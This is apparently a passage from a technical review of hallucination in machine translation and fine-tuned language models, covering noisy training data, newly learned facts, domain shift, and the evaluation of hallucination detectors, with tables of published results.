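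The unique–unique model's hallucinations were the easiest to miss, because its error rate was only moderately higher (13.9%) and they were not copies of training transcripts. It hallucinated more when the researchers put a burst of noise at the start of a recording. The burst had no such effect on models trained with mismatched transcripts from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings that are often already noisy. The mismatched transcripts still caused those models to hallucinate, so the effect of the training noise carried over to the second collection.

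In another kind of bad pair, the target is a copy of the source. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, put such copies into translation data at rates from 0.1% to 50%. When about 10% of training examples were copies, about 50% of the translations produced with beam search were copies. An untranslated copy is not a hallucination, since it adds no unsupported content, but the experiment shows that a small share of bad data can lead to a large share of bad output.

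The reason lies partly in how beam search chooses. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to copying the sentence and divides the other 90% among hundreds of acceptable translations, none of which gets more than 2%. The copy is then the single most probable output, although the model strongly favours translating. Müller and Sennrich compared beam search with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of n outputs at random from the model and picks the one most similar to the rest:

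y* = the sᵢ with the highest value of (1/n) Σⱼ u(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where s₁ to sₙ are the sampled outputs and u is a similarity score such as chrF. Good translations resemble one another, while a copy resembles none of them. This method reduced the share of copies from about 50% to under 10% with the same training data.

Müller and Sennrich call their setting artificial because developers can easily remove copies from a dataset. The same arithmetic may still apply to the unique–repeat pattern, where probability is also concentrated on one wrong sentence instead of being spread over many different ones. The rate of bad output in such an experiment depends on the decoding method as well as the data.

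### The same causes in systems that nobody corrupted

These experiments show that bad pairs can cause hallucinations, but not whether they do so in ordinary systems. The copied sentences offer a way to check. If natural hallucinations arise the same way as those under unique–repeat noise, fully detached outputs should appear word for word in the training data.

Guerreiro and colleagues looked for them in the output of their undisturbed German–English system. Their annotators marked 118 translations as fully detached, but only 44 of these were distinct, so the system had given the same few sentences for many different sources. That resembles the unique–repeat model, but only 4 of the 44 sentences were exact copies of a training target. The others shared long stretches with the training data, which is weaker evidence because correct translations presumably do too.

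They also found that most hallucinations were easy to correct. They generated ten new translations with random parts of the network switched off, and kept the one with the best automatic quality score. Among translations flagged as suspicious, this cut the rate of hallucinations to a third. They conclude that most hallucinations come from bad luck during generation, not a deep defect in the model. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to correct, which is consistent with their being more closely connected to the training data.

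Multilingual models provide more direct evidence for hallucinations with offensive content. Guerreiro and colleagues found such hallucinations in the M2M-100 models, almost all of them in translations into languages with little training data. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic text. The same toxic sentences appeared for several unrelated sources and in models of different sizes. The researchers searched the web-crawled collections behind the training data and found reference translations that matched these outputs exactly. One would expect this pattern from unique–repeat noise, although toxic outputs are a conspicuous minority of hallucinations.

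A distilled model can inherit particular hallucinations from its teacher and still hallucinate less often overall. SMaLL100, which was distilled from the largest M2M-100 model, reproduced some of that model's toxic hallucinations word for word. Yet for languages with little data, it hallucinated on 2.4% of sentences on average, compared with 11.2% for the larger model. Its developers trained it on equal amounts of data for every language pair and gave it a much smaller decoder, which may have made it depend more on the source text.

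Removing real noise from the training data tests its effect better than adding artificial noise. In the *SALTED* experiment, standard filtering of the training data reduced the detected hallucinations in a million translations from 37 to none. The naturally occurring bad data had caused hallucinations, but at a rate thousands of times lower than on Raunak and colleagues' 21 sentences.

### Teaching a language model facts it does not know

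Even a true training example can cause problems for a language model that answers questions from memory. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. If an example answer contains a fact the model never learned, fine-tuning trains the model to give an answer it has no basis for. Several researchers had suspected that this teaches models to make things up.

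Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" (Hubbard County). To find out what the model already knew, they put each question to it with ten different sets of example questions. Each time they recorded its most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions:

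- HighlyKnown: the most probable answer was right all ten times.
- MaybeKnown: it was right some of the time.
- WeaklyKnown: it was never right, but at least one random answer was.
- Unknown: none of the 170 answers was right.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions with correct answers, changing only the mix of categories. In one condition they stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. In the other they continued for 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every training answer. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model could answer the question correctly before fine-tuning.

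| Fine-tuning questions | All test questions, early stop | All, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, early stop | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes on Unknown questions, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown test questions wrong. The harm appeared only once the model learned the new answers, which took much longer than learning to give answers it already knew. When half the training questions were Unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. Removing the Unknown questions made almost no difference at the early stopping point but prevented most of the later fall.

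Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear formula fitted across all their training runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples).

Each additional tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned facts lowered accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The effect was smaller but still present for question types that did not occur in fine-tuning.

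They also replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, down from 57%, but it also answered only 36% correctly, down from 43%.

### Why unknown facts do damage

One explanation is that the model learns to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this with Meta's Llama 2 7B in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it can still reduce its errors by learning which answers are common for those questions. It should then give those answers whenever a question is unfamiliar.

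In one experiment with four-option questions, the correct answers were split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar training questions, and among all four options for familiar ones. The more unfamiliar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. When the answers in both groups were split evenly among all four options, the predictions approached that split instead. In another experiment, labelling unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" made the model give that answer mainly on unfamiliar test questions. Assigning the same number of these labels without regard to familiarity did not have this effect. As with the four noise patterns in translation, the kind of failure depended on the content of the difficult examples.

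Guessing doesn't easily explain why a model would lose facts it knew well. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first reproduced the loss with newer models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on 8,000 facts the models knew and 8,000 they didn't. In the smallest model, accuracy on other facts it knew well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the model already knew all the training facts.

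They then taught the model invented places and their countries. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by at most 4. This suggests that learning to guess was not the main cause of the drop, since it should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts in both cases.

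Kaplan and colleagues propose that new facts interfere with old ones stored in a similar way. In their simplified model, one training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η × g(y) × ρ,

where η is the learning rate, g(y) is how strongly the new fact's answer pushes the model towards y, and ρ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new and old subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes "Greece" a little more likely as the answer for Milan. A random code pushes just as hard, but its similarity to Milan is lower. To check the prediction, they made names that were partly realistic. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the same order as the names' similarity to real cities before fine-tuning.

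Interference and guessing can both contribute to hallucination, since Kang and colleagues studied questions the model could not answer, while Kaplan and colleagues studied questions it had been able to answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts in their tests because they feared that these would behave differently from real ones. The result with random codes shows that this concern was justified, since someone who used only random codes would have concluded that new facts are almost harmless.

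### How real fine-tuning data compares

Real fine-tuning data contains facts that models don't know. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured the share in OASST1, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They split 3,468 example answers into separate claims, wrote five factual-knowledge questions about each claim, and sampled two answers to each question from Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got an answer that supported it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. By this measure, the model knew 79% of the claims. The unknown share, about a fifth, is smaller than in the mixes that did the most damage in the controlled experiments, but still substantial.

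Becker and colleagues then changed the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals the same. They asked the fine-tuned models to write about 500 varied topics and 500 people, and checked the claims in the answers against outside sources.

| Known share in training | Claims supported, topics | Refusals, topics | Claims supported, people | Refusals, people |
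|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

Cutting the share of known claims from 50% to zero made no clear difference, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage grew in proportion to the unknown facts learned. The model trained only on known claims refused to write about 214 of the 500 people. The percentages exclude refusals, so part of that model's advantage comes from skipping difficult cases.

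Removing the unknown claims from the full dataset produced the same trade-off. In the biographies, the supported share of claims rose from 36% to 56%. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also halved, from 5,061 to 2,561.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested real data by fine-tuning their smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. Final accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs, but only 2.6 points below the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. They nearly eliminated the loss by updating only the attention layers, or by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities, two remedies they had developed on the artificial mix. The cause and the remedies thus carried over to real data better than the size of the effect.

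Ordinary practice reduces the harm further. Developers seldom train for 50 passes, and when training stopped early, Gekhman and colleagues' natural mix, about a third of it Unknown, performed as well as any other. They note that Llama 3's developers already match fine-tuning examples to what the model knows. Later stages of training also change the hallucination rate. When Becker and colleagues tested successive public versions of OLMo 3 7B, 31% of the claims in its biographies were supported after supervised fine-tuning and 52% after the final stage, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. A hallucination rate measured straight after fine-tuning may therefore differ greatly from the rate of the model people eventually use.

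## Testing translation systems on unfamiliar subject matter

Domain shift makes hallucinations frequent even when a system is trained on sound translations and given ordinary sentences, if those sentences come from a different kind of text. Koehn and Knowles set out the usual test design in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), training a separate system on each of several collections, such as law and software text, and testing every system on all of them. The neural systems did about as well as the older statistical ones on familiar text, but worse in almost every case on unfamiliar text.

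Neural systems had improved by 2019, when Müller and colleagues repeated the comparison to find out whether the problem remained. They also examined the bad translations by hand. BLEU scores cannot replace this inspection.

### A system trained only on medical text

Müller and colleagues trained two translation systems, a standard neural transformer and a statistical system, on the same 1.1 million German–English sentence pairs from medical documents. They then tested both on 2,000 sentences from each of five domains: medicine, law, IT, film subtitles and the Koran.

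The neural system often defaulted to medical language. It translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". Its translation of a sentence comparing Turkish with Chinese production mentioned a "Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell", a type of cell used to make drugs.

To check whether the other domains were simply harder to translate, Müller and colleagues also trained systems on all five domains. The table gives BLEU scores and the share of words in each test set that do not occur in the medical training data.

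| Test text | Unknown words | Statistical, medical training | Neural, medical training | Neural, training on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.4% | 58.4 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 9.4% | 19.8 | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| IT | 20.1% | 21.4 | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Subtitles | 18.2% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Koran | 18.6% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 15.9 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar texts are not inherently harder. That is clearly right for law, where the score rose from 25.3 to 62.3 once the training data included legal text. The scores for subtitles and the Koran also rose by about 15 points but stayed below 20, so unfamiliarity was only part of the problem there. One possible reason is that human translations of such texts are freer, and BLEU gives little credit to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Unknown words do not fully explain the low scores, because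 the IT text has the most of them but scored far higher than the subtitles.

The two medical systems had almost the same average BLEU score over the four unfamiliar domains, 11.8 for the statistical one and 11.7 for the neural one, but they failed in different ways. The paper's main author judged 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them, rating adequacy against the source and fluency from the translation alone. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partially fluent. The sample also included human reference translations, presented as if they came from another system.

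| Translation | Hallucinations, medical text | Hallucinations, average of the other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |

The statistical system's 4% excludes mistranslations that were too broken to count as fluent. Much of its output was this broken, and on the Koran the author rated only 2% of its translations fluent, against 36% for the neural system. The definition covers errors that a reader who doesn't know German would have trouble noticing.

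With about 400 unfamiliar sentences, sampling error alone means the true rate behind the 35% could be anywhere from about 30% to 40%, and a different annotator might have classified some sentences differently. The 2% on medical text is even less certain, because it represents only two sentences in a hundred. The author also classed 2% of the human translations as hallucinations, so the medical figure may be made up entirely of loose translations and errors of judgement. The true rate on familiar text could be much closer to the 0.02% found in undisturbed German–English translation. If so, domain shift multiplied the rate by far more than the factor of 17 implied by the table.

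### How a wrong start becomes a hallucination

In ordinary training, a translation model always continues a human translation, but in use it continues its own output, which may contain errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model trained only to continue correct translations may rely too heavily on its earlier output, so that one wrong word leads to another. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination.

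Ordinary training minimises

L = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ −log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the first sum runs over pairs of a source x and a human translation y. Wang and Sennrich compared this with Minimum Risk Training, which scores whole translations that the model itself produces. It minimises the expected loss, or risk:

R = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_ỹ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y).

Here ỹ is a possible output of the model, and Δ measures how far it is from the human translation y. Wang and Sennrich used 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score for Δ. Since nobody can list every possible output, they sampled four translations of each source sentence and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1:

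P̃(ỹ | x) = P(ỹ | x)^α / Σ_y′ P(y′ | x)^α,

where the sum runs over the sampled translations and α controls how much weight the most probable ones receive.

Suppose one of the four samples is a hallucination with a rescaled probability of 0.4 and a loss of 1, and each of the others has a loss of 0.5. The risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Halving the hallucination's probability reduces the risk to 0.6, so training tends to lower that probability. The samples also contain the model's own wrong words, so the model is trained on situations it will meet in use.

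Wang and Sennrich first trained a system on the medical data in the ordinary way, then continued with Minimum Risk Training. Two native German speakers judged 500 translations of unfamiliar text from each system, using the same definition of hallucination as Müller and colleagues. The hallucination rate fell from 33% to 26% after Minimum Risk Training. In a second pair of systems, trained without label smoothing (a technique that discourages overconfident predictions), it fell from 35% to 29%. Both reductions were statistically significant. On medical text, Minimum Risk Training made almost no difference to BLEU (58.8 against 58.9), so a developer who tested only on familiar text would have seen no benefit.

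Minimum Risk Training replaced only some hallucinations with good translations. The ordinary system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" (we found him) as "Do not pass it", and Minimum Risk Training improved this to "We have found it". But a line from the Koran about not listening to deniers changed from "Do not drive or use machines" to "Do not apply to dleugner". The annotators rated the second version less fluent, and lower fluency can remove a sentence from the hallucination count even if the translation is still inadequate. Wang and Sennrich still consider the second version preferable because it is at least an attempt to translate the source.

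The annotators agreed on adequacy for 82% of the sentences that both judged, and on fluency for 66%. Some agreement would occur by chance, which the kappa coefficient takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement between annotators gave a κ of 0.54 for adequacy, where chance agreement was 61%, and 0.44 for fluency. When the annotators judged the same items again, their agreement with themselves was much higher (0.79 and 0.77). Each apparently applied a fairly steady standard, but their standards differed slightly, so the exact rates depend on who does the judging. It therefore helps that the two research groups found similar rates for ordinary systems using different annotators.

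### Why the same weakness does less harm on familiar text

To look for the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich calculated the probability that the medical system gave to each token of a correct translation. They did the same for "distractors", unrelated sentences of the same length drawn at random from the medical test set. On unfamiliar text, the system gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the tokens of both sentences similar probabilities.

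A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the first few tokens largely determine whether the correct translation or a hallucination scores higher. A hallucination is unlikely to overtake a correct translation whose opening is a thousand times as probable, but if that opening is only twice as probable, a small advantage in the later tokens is enough. On familiar text, the medical system gave the first few correct tokens much higher probabilities than the distractors'. The later tokens showed a similar trend on familiar and unfamiliar text, which suggests that the system relied too heavily on its earlier output in both cases. Domain shift therefore exposed an existing weakness by removing the strong start that normally compensates for it.

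The same mechanism explains why a larger beam can lead to more hallucinations, even though it keeps more partial translations and so should help the system find a better one. With a larger beam, an improbable opening is more likely to stay in the beam until the later tokens, where a hallucination is no longer at a disadvantage. The next table shows hallucination rates on unfamiliar text for the systems with label smoothing.

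| Partial translations kept | Ordinary training | Minimum Risk Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 24% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |

The rates in the first and last rows come from 200 sentences per system, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall rise with beam size is clearer.

Müller and Sennrich replaced beam search with minimum Bayes risk decoding on the medical domain-shift test, having also used the method against copied sentences in the training data. The method picks the sample most similar to the rest, so an unrelated sentence should not be chosen as long as it is uncommon among the samples. It beat beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains and produced fewer hallucinations. On familiar text, it came close to beam search but didn't beat it.

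That hallucination count included only outputs with a chrF score below 1% against the reference, so the rates are not comparable with the 35% from human judgement. A fluent but wrong translation can easily share more than 1% of its character sequences with the reference. Later versions of the method compare samples using neural quality scores. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), human evaluators found no clear effect of domain on the quality of the resulting translations, though they counted errors in general, not hallucinations specifically.

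### Results from other training data

The size of the effect depends on the training and test texts. *Progressive Translation* (Wang, Liu and Lam, 2023) reports a hallucination rate of 39% for an ordinary system in the medical test. Four remedies reduced it to between 28% and 30%. One of the simplest trained the system to write a word-for-word translation before the final one, which explicitly links the final version to the source.

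Another system, trained on TED talks and tested on IT, law and medicine, hallucinated on only 11% of the sentences, although it had far less training data than the medical system. Talks may prepare a system for other kinds of text better than medical documents do, but the test also left out subtitles and the Koran, the two domains with the lowest scores in the earlier experiment. The annotators agreed less closely than Wang and Sennrich's (κ was 0.48 for adequacy and 0.30 for fluency), so the difference between 39% and the earlier 33% or 35% may not be significant.

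Wang and colleagues then trained systems on increasing amounts of subtitle text, from 200,000 to 20 million sentence pairs. More data improved the translation of unfamiliar text and reduced their full method's advantage over ordinary training from 4.3 BLEU points to 0.9. They did not count hallucinations in this experiment, but the result raises the question of whether domain shift still causes trouble for models with much more training data.

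### Medical text and large multilingual models

In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues tested how unfamiliar subject matter affects hallucination in the M2M-100 and SMaLL100 translation models. The M2M-100 models were trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. The researchers compared the models on FLORES, a set of sentences from Wikipedia, and TICO, a set of texts about COVID-19, including medical papers and news articles. Both tests used the same 18 translation directions, to and from English for nine other languages.

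The table gives the average hallucination rate on Wikipedia text, followed by the rate on medical text.

| Model | Little training data | Medium | Much training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 0.45% → 0.43% | 0.06% → 0.08% | 0.01% → 0 |
| M2M-100, small | 7.78% → 6.26% | 0.09% → 0.17% | 0.02% → 0.02% |
| M2M-100, medium | 3.48% → 2.17% | 0.27% → 0.36% | 0.01% → 0 |
| M2M-100, large | 1.01% → 0.60% | 0.03% → 0.02% | 0 → 0 |

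For languages with little training data, every model hallucinated less often on the medical text. For languages with a moderate amount, three of the four models hallucinated more often on it, and the small M2M-100 model's rate nearly doubled, though from a very low level. None of these changes was close to the jump from 2% to 35%. The amount of training data for a language affected the hallucination rate far more than whether the text was medical.

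Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the web contains text from so many domains that medical writing is no longer much of a shift for these models. The earlier control experiment supports this, since adding legal text to the training data removed most of the difficulty in translating it. But the multilingual models also differ from the 2019 system in size, languages and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broad training data. A direct test would train the same large model with and without medical text.

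Part of the contrast also arises because the studies measured hallucination differently. Guerreiro and colleagues used automatic detectors designed to catch severe failures, while Müller and colleagues counted any fluent translation that a person judged inadequate, so 35% and 0.02% are hard to compare directly. This difference does not explain why the rate rose sharply between domains in one study and hardly changed in the other, because each study used the same method for both kinds of text.

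Specialist text, then, is not necessarily unfamiliar text. What matters is whether the model has learned from something similar.

### Where models still meet unfamiliar text

Narrow fine-tuning can bring back the problem of domain shift, even in a language model pretrained on varied text. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same kinds of German–English text as the earlier experiments. It translated unfamiliar text better than conventional systems, but when they trained it on the Koran and tested it on law, it lost as much as 40 BLEU points. The 13-billion-parameter version did better than the 7-billion-parameter one but did not close the gap.

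Pang and colleagues give a much milder example of hallucination than the sentence about pharmacokinetics. A model fine-tuned on medical text translated "Tatort" (crime scene) as "the scene of the accident", replacing the crime with something more common in medical writing. The rest of the sentence was accurate. They report no hallucination rate, so the example shows how the kind of error may change, but not how often such errors occur.

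For some languages, researchers have to train on a single domain. Müller and colleagues give the example of Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers. They trained a neural system on legal text and press releases, and its BLEU score fell from 52.5 on legal text to 18.9 on blog posts.

Bible translation is a more extreme case. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (Setiawan, Merx and Lau, 2026) cites figures showing that by August 2025, 2,574 languages had a complete New Testament but only 776 had a complete Old Testament. The researchers studied Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers and almost no other digital text. They fine-tuned NLLB, a multilingual translation model, on the New Testament and tested it on 500 verses of Genesis. In Genesis, 25.9% of the English source words were absent from the training text, compared with 8.1% in the New Testament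 verses they had held back. The model's score on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, fell from 36.2 on the New Testament verses to 27.1 on Genesis, and it often got stuck repeating the same words.

This closely matches the design of the 2019 experiment, but people actually need this task done. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model from 2025, could not do it alone because it had no prior knowledge of Dhao, but it could repair the other system's drafts when Setiawan and colleagues gave it a dictionary and relevant example sentences. The combined system scored 35.2, nearly as high as the original system on familiar text. On spBLEU, it recovered only part of the loss, scoring 19.9 compared with the original system's 25.2 on the New Testament. Setiawan and colleagues report that the language model cut off repetition loops, but they did not measure hallucination rates before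 and after.

A model can also be trained on two languages but have little training in translating between them. The medium-sized M2M-100 model hallucinated on nearly half of its translations in directions such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, for which it had little or no paired training data. The text came from Wikipedia, so the difficulty was due to the language pair rather than the subject.

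Hallucinations remain rare in well-resourced languages, even across a broad mix of text. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, the paper that presents the Alibaba benchmark, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had four commercial language models translate about four million English texts into 11 languages. Three other models screened the roughly 16 million translations, and linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or about 0.03%. The rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters, lowest for those between 100 and 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. Wu and colleagues suggest that very short texts give a model too little context.

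Wu and colleagues count untranslated text and translations into the wrong language as hallucinations, along with unsupported content. Wrong-language outputs made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, while Qwen3-Max's failures were mostly invented additions. In one example of an invented addition, a model correctly translated a remark about getting a television box for upstairs, but added that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. When 17 models translated the 5,435 difficult texts again, their hallucination rates ranged from 33% to 84%. These rates are similar to those from the medical experiment, but they come from texts that Wu and colleagues chose because at least one model had already failed on them.

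Text can also be unfamiliar because it includes events or words that appeared after a model's training data ends. *NEO-BENCH* (2024) tested language models and translation systems on sentences containing recently coined words. Replacing a near-synonym with one of these words cut translation performance nearly in half on average, according to a summary in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). Some of that loss comes from the difficulty of the task, since a new concept may have no equivalent in the other language and the translator then has to explain it.

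Newer models still know recent words less well than older words. *KoAGE* (2026) tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on Korean words coined before their training data ended. Accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points higher for each additional year a word had been in use, after controlling for how often the word appeared in a large collection of text. The models also knew frequent words better. The test measured word knowledge, not translation, and a model can sometimes work out a new word from its parts. But if exposure matters this much, a company's private abbreviations and product names could be harder still, because they may never appear in public text. A test set built from public web pages would miss that difficulty.

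## Whether detectors and rankings hold for undisturbed translation

Researchers have used stress tests to develop hallucination detectors and to compare translation models. In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues tested which detectors work on natural hallucinations, using the undisturbed German–English system that produced the sentence about friendly hotel staff.

The system was a standard transformer with about 77 million parameters, tested without domain shift or added noise. The researchers had removed mismatched pairs from the test sentences. Without that step, a detector that compares translations with human references would have raised false alarms wherever the reference was wrong.

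### Ten detectors on clean text

Two of the ten detectors compared are yes-or-no rules. The others score each translation, and the researchers flagged the worst-scoring 0.4%, about 5,000 translations per detector.

| Detector | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Output that the translation model itself considered improbable | Best of those that need no human reference |
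| COMET | Low quality compared with a human reference | About as good as log-probability |
| chrF | Little overlap with a human reference | Clearly worse than COMET |
| Ignored source words | Many source words that receive little attention | Second to log-probability among methods without a reference |
| Dissimilarity | Output unlike ten others that the model generates for the same sentence | Found a good share of hallucinations |
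| Attention to the end | Attention concentrated on the source's end-of-sentence token | Almost all flagged translations were correct |
| Repeated phrases | Phrases repeated more often than in the source | All 32 flagged translations were hallucinations, but it missed 54 of the 86 oscillatory ones |
| Repeated outputs | The same translation for different sources | 10 of 47 flagged translations were hallucinations |
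| Trained word detector | Words that look like replacements for the right ones | Most flagged translations were correct |
| COMET-QE | Low estimated quality, judged without a reference | Flagged mostly wrong translations, but few hallucinations |

The 1% chrF cut-off from research on domain shift flagged only two of the 1.3 million clean translations. The problem was more the cut-off than chrF itself, which easily detected fully detached hallucinations when the researchers instead flagged the translations with the lowest 0.4% of chrF scores.

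Attention to the end-of-sentence token failed as a detector for a different reason. Earlier researchers had noticed this pattern in hallucinating systems and took it as a sign that the model was ignoring the source. But on clean text, most translations that showed it were correct, so a detector based on it would mostly flag correct translations, even if it also caught most hallucinations.

The trained word detector came from earlier work in which researchers replaced words in correct translations and trained a language model to find the replacements. The corrupted sentences stayed fluent and close to the originals, so the training data probably included nothing like a sentence about ticket prices translated as one about a hotel. But the detector was the best of the ten at finding mistranslated names, which resemble the replacements it was trained on.

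COMET-QE missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations. This matters because some earlier methods, including Raunak and colleagues', flagged a translation only if an automatic measure also rated its quality as low. When Guerreiro and colleagues added this condition using COMET-QE, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations they had found using log-probability.

Log-probability costs almost nothing, since the model computes it anyway while translating. For an output of L tokens, the score is

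(1/L) × Σₖ log P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

Dividing by L keeps long translations from scoring worse just because they have more tokens. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the score is about −0.20. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the score is about −0.83, which is more suspicious. The researchers recommend choosing the cut-off on clean, familiar text, and found that 10,000 translations gave nearly the same cut-offs as the whole collection.

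### What the annotated sample can show

The researchers used detectors to choose the 3,415 translations that professional translators read, so the sample was not random. For each scoring detector, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and drew 250 more from its flagged set. Hallucinations make up 9% of the sample, but better detectors would have raised that figure even if the system had hallucinated no more often.

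The selection also affects the comparison of detectors, because a hallucination that all ten missed had almost no chance of entering the sample. The finding that log-probability was the best detector therefore applies only to hallucinations that at least one of the ten could find. The translators agreed closely on which outputs were fully detached (κ of 0.89) or oscillatory (0.86), but much less on which were strongly detached (0.45), so results for that group are less certain.

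The sample was better suited to testing a remedy. The researchers took 200 translations that log-probability had flagged and replaced each with the best of ten new attempts, the method that cut hallucinations to a third. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. Most of the ordinary errors disappeared along with the hallucinations, and nearly all the correct translations stayed correct. COMET-QE chose better replacements than log-probability did, although it had been one of the worst detectors, so a measure that is poor at finding hallucinations among millions of translations can still be good at choosing between translations of one sentence.

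### Symptoms that carried over from altered inputs

The trained word detector failed on natural hallucinations, but artificial examples can still be useful if they resemble real failures. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues used artificial examples to build a more successful detector in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They altered 50,000 English training sentences with misspellings, capital letters and extra words, and kept 2,200 cases in which an acceptable Chinese translation became a hallucination. This gave them pairs of acceptable and hallucinated translations from nearly identical sources.

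They then calculated source contribution, which measures how much each source word influenced each word of the output. Their method, layerwise relevance propagation, works backwards through the network from a predicted token. It divides the influence on that token between the source tokens xᵢ and the earlier output tokens yⱼ, so that the shares add up to 1:

Σᵢ Rₜ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Rₜ(yⱼ) = 1,

where Rₜ is the share of influence on the output token at step t.

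The first sum was slightly higher for hallucinations, by about 0.1, though it should have been lower if hallucination simply meant ignoring the source. Hallucinations differed in how the contributions were distributed. A few source words near the beginning had most of the influence, and the pattern hardly changed from one output word to the next, whereas in normal translation the influential words change as the output progresses.

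Xu and colleagues measured this lack of movement by comparing the contributions at neighbouring stretches of the output using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. For example, if a source has two words that contribute 0.8 and 0.1 at one step, the similarity is 1 if their contributions stay the same at the next step and about 0.25 if they swap.

In the earlier experiment with random openings, the source lost influence on the output. Xu and colleagues suggest that those outputs differed from real ones because the model had not written the openings itself. Findings may therefore fail to carry over even between artificial conditions.

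They trained their classifier, which had fewer than 400 parameters, on these patterns, using only artificial hallucinations, about 1,000 examples in all. They tested it on translations of unaltered text, using labels from bilingual annotators. The next table gives each detector's AUC as a percentage. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other translation, so guessing would score 50.

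| Detector | German–English, EU law | English–Chinese, TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Source contributions | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same patterns measured from attention | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER, similarity in meaning | 89.5 | 75.3 |
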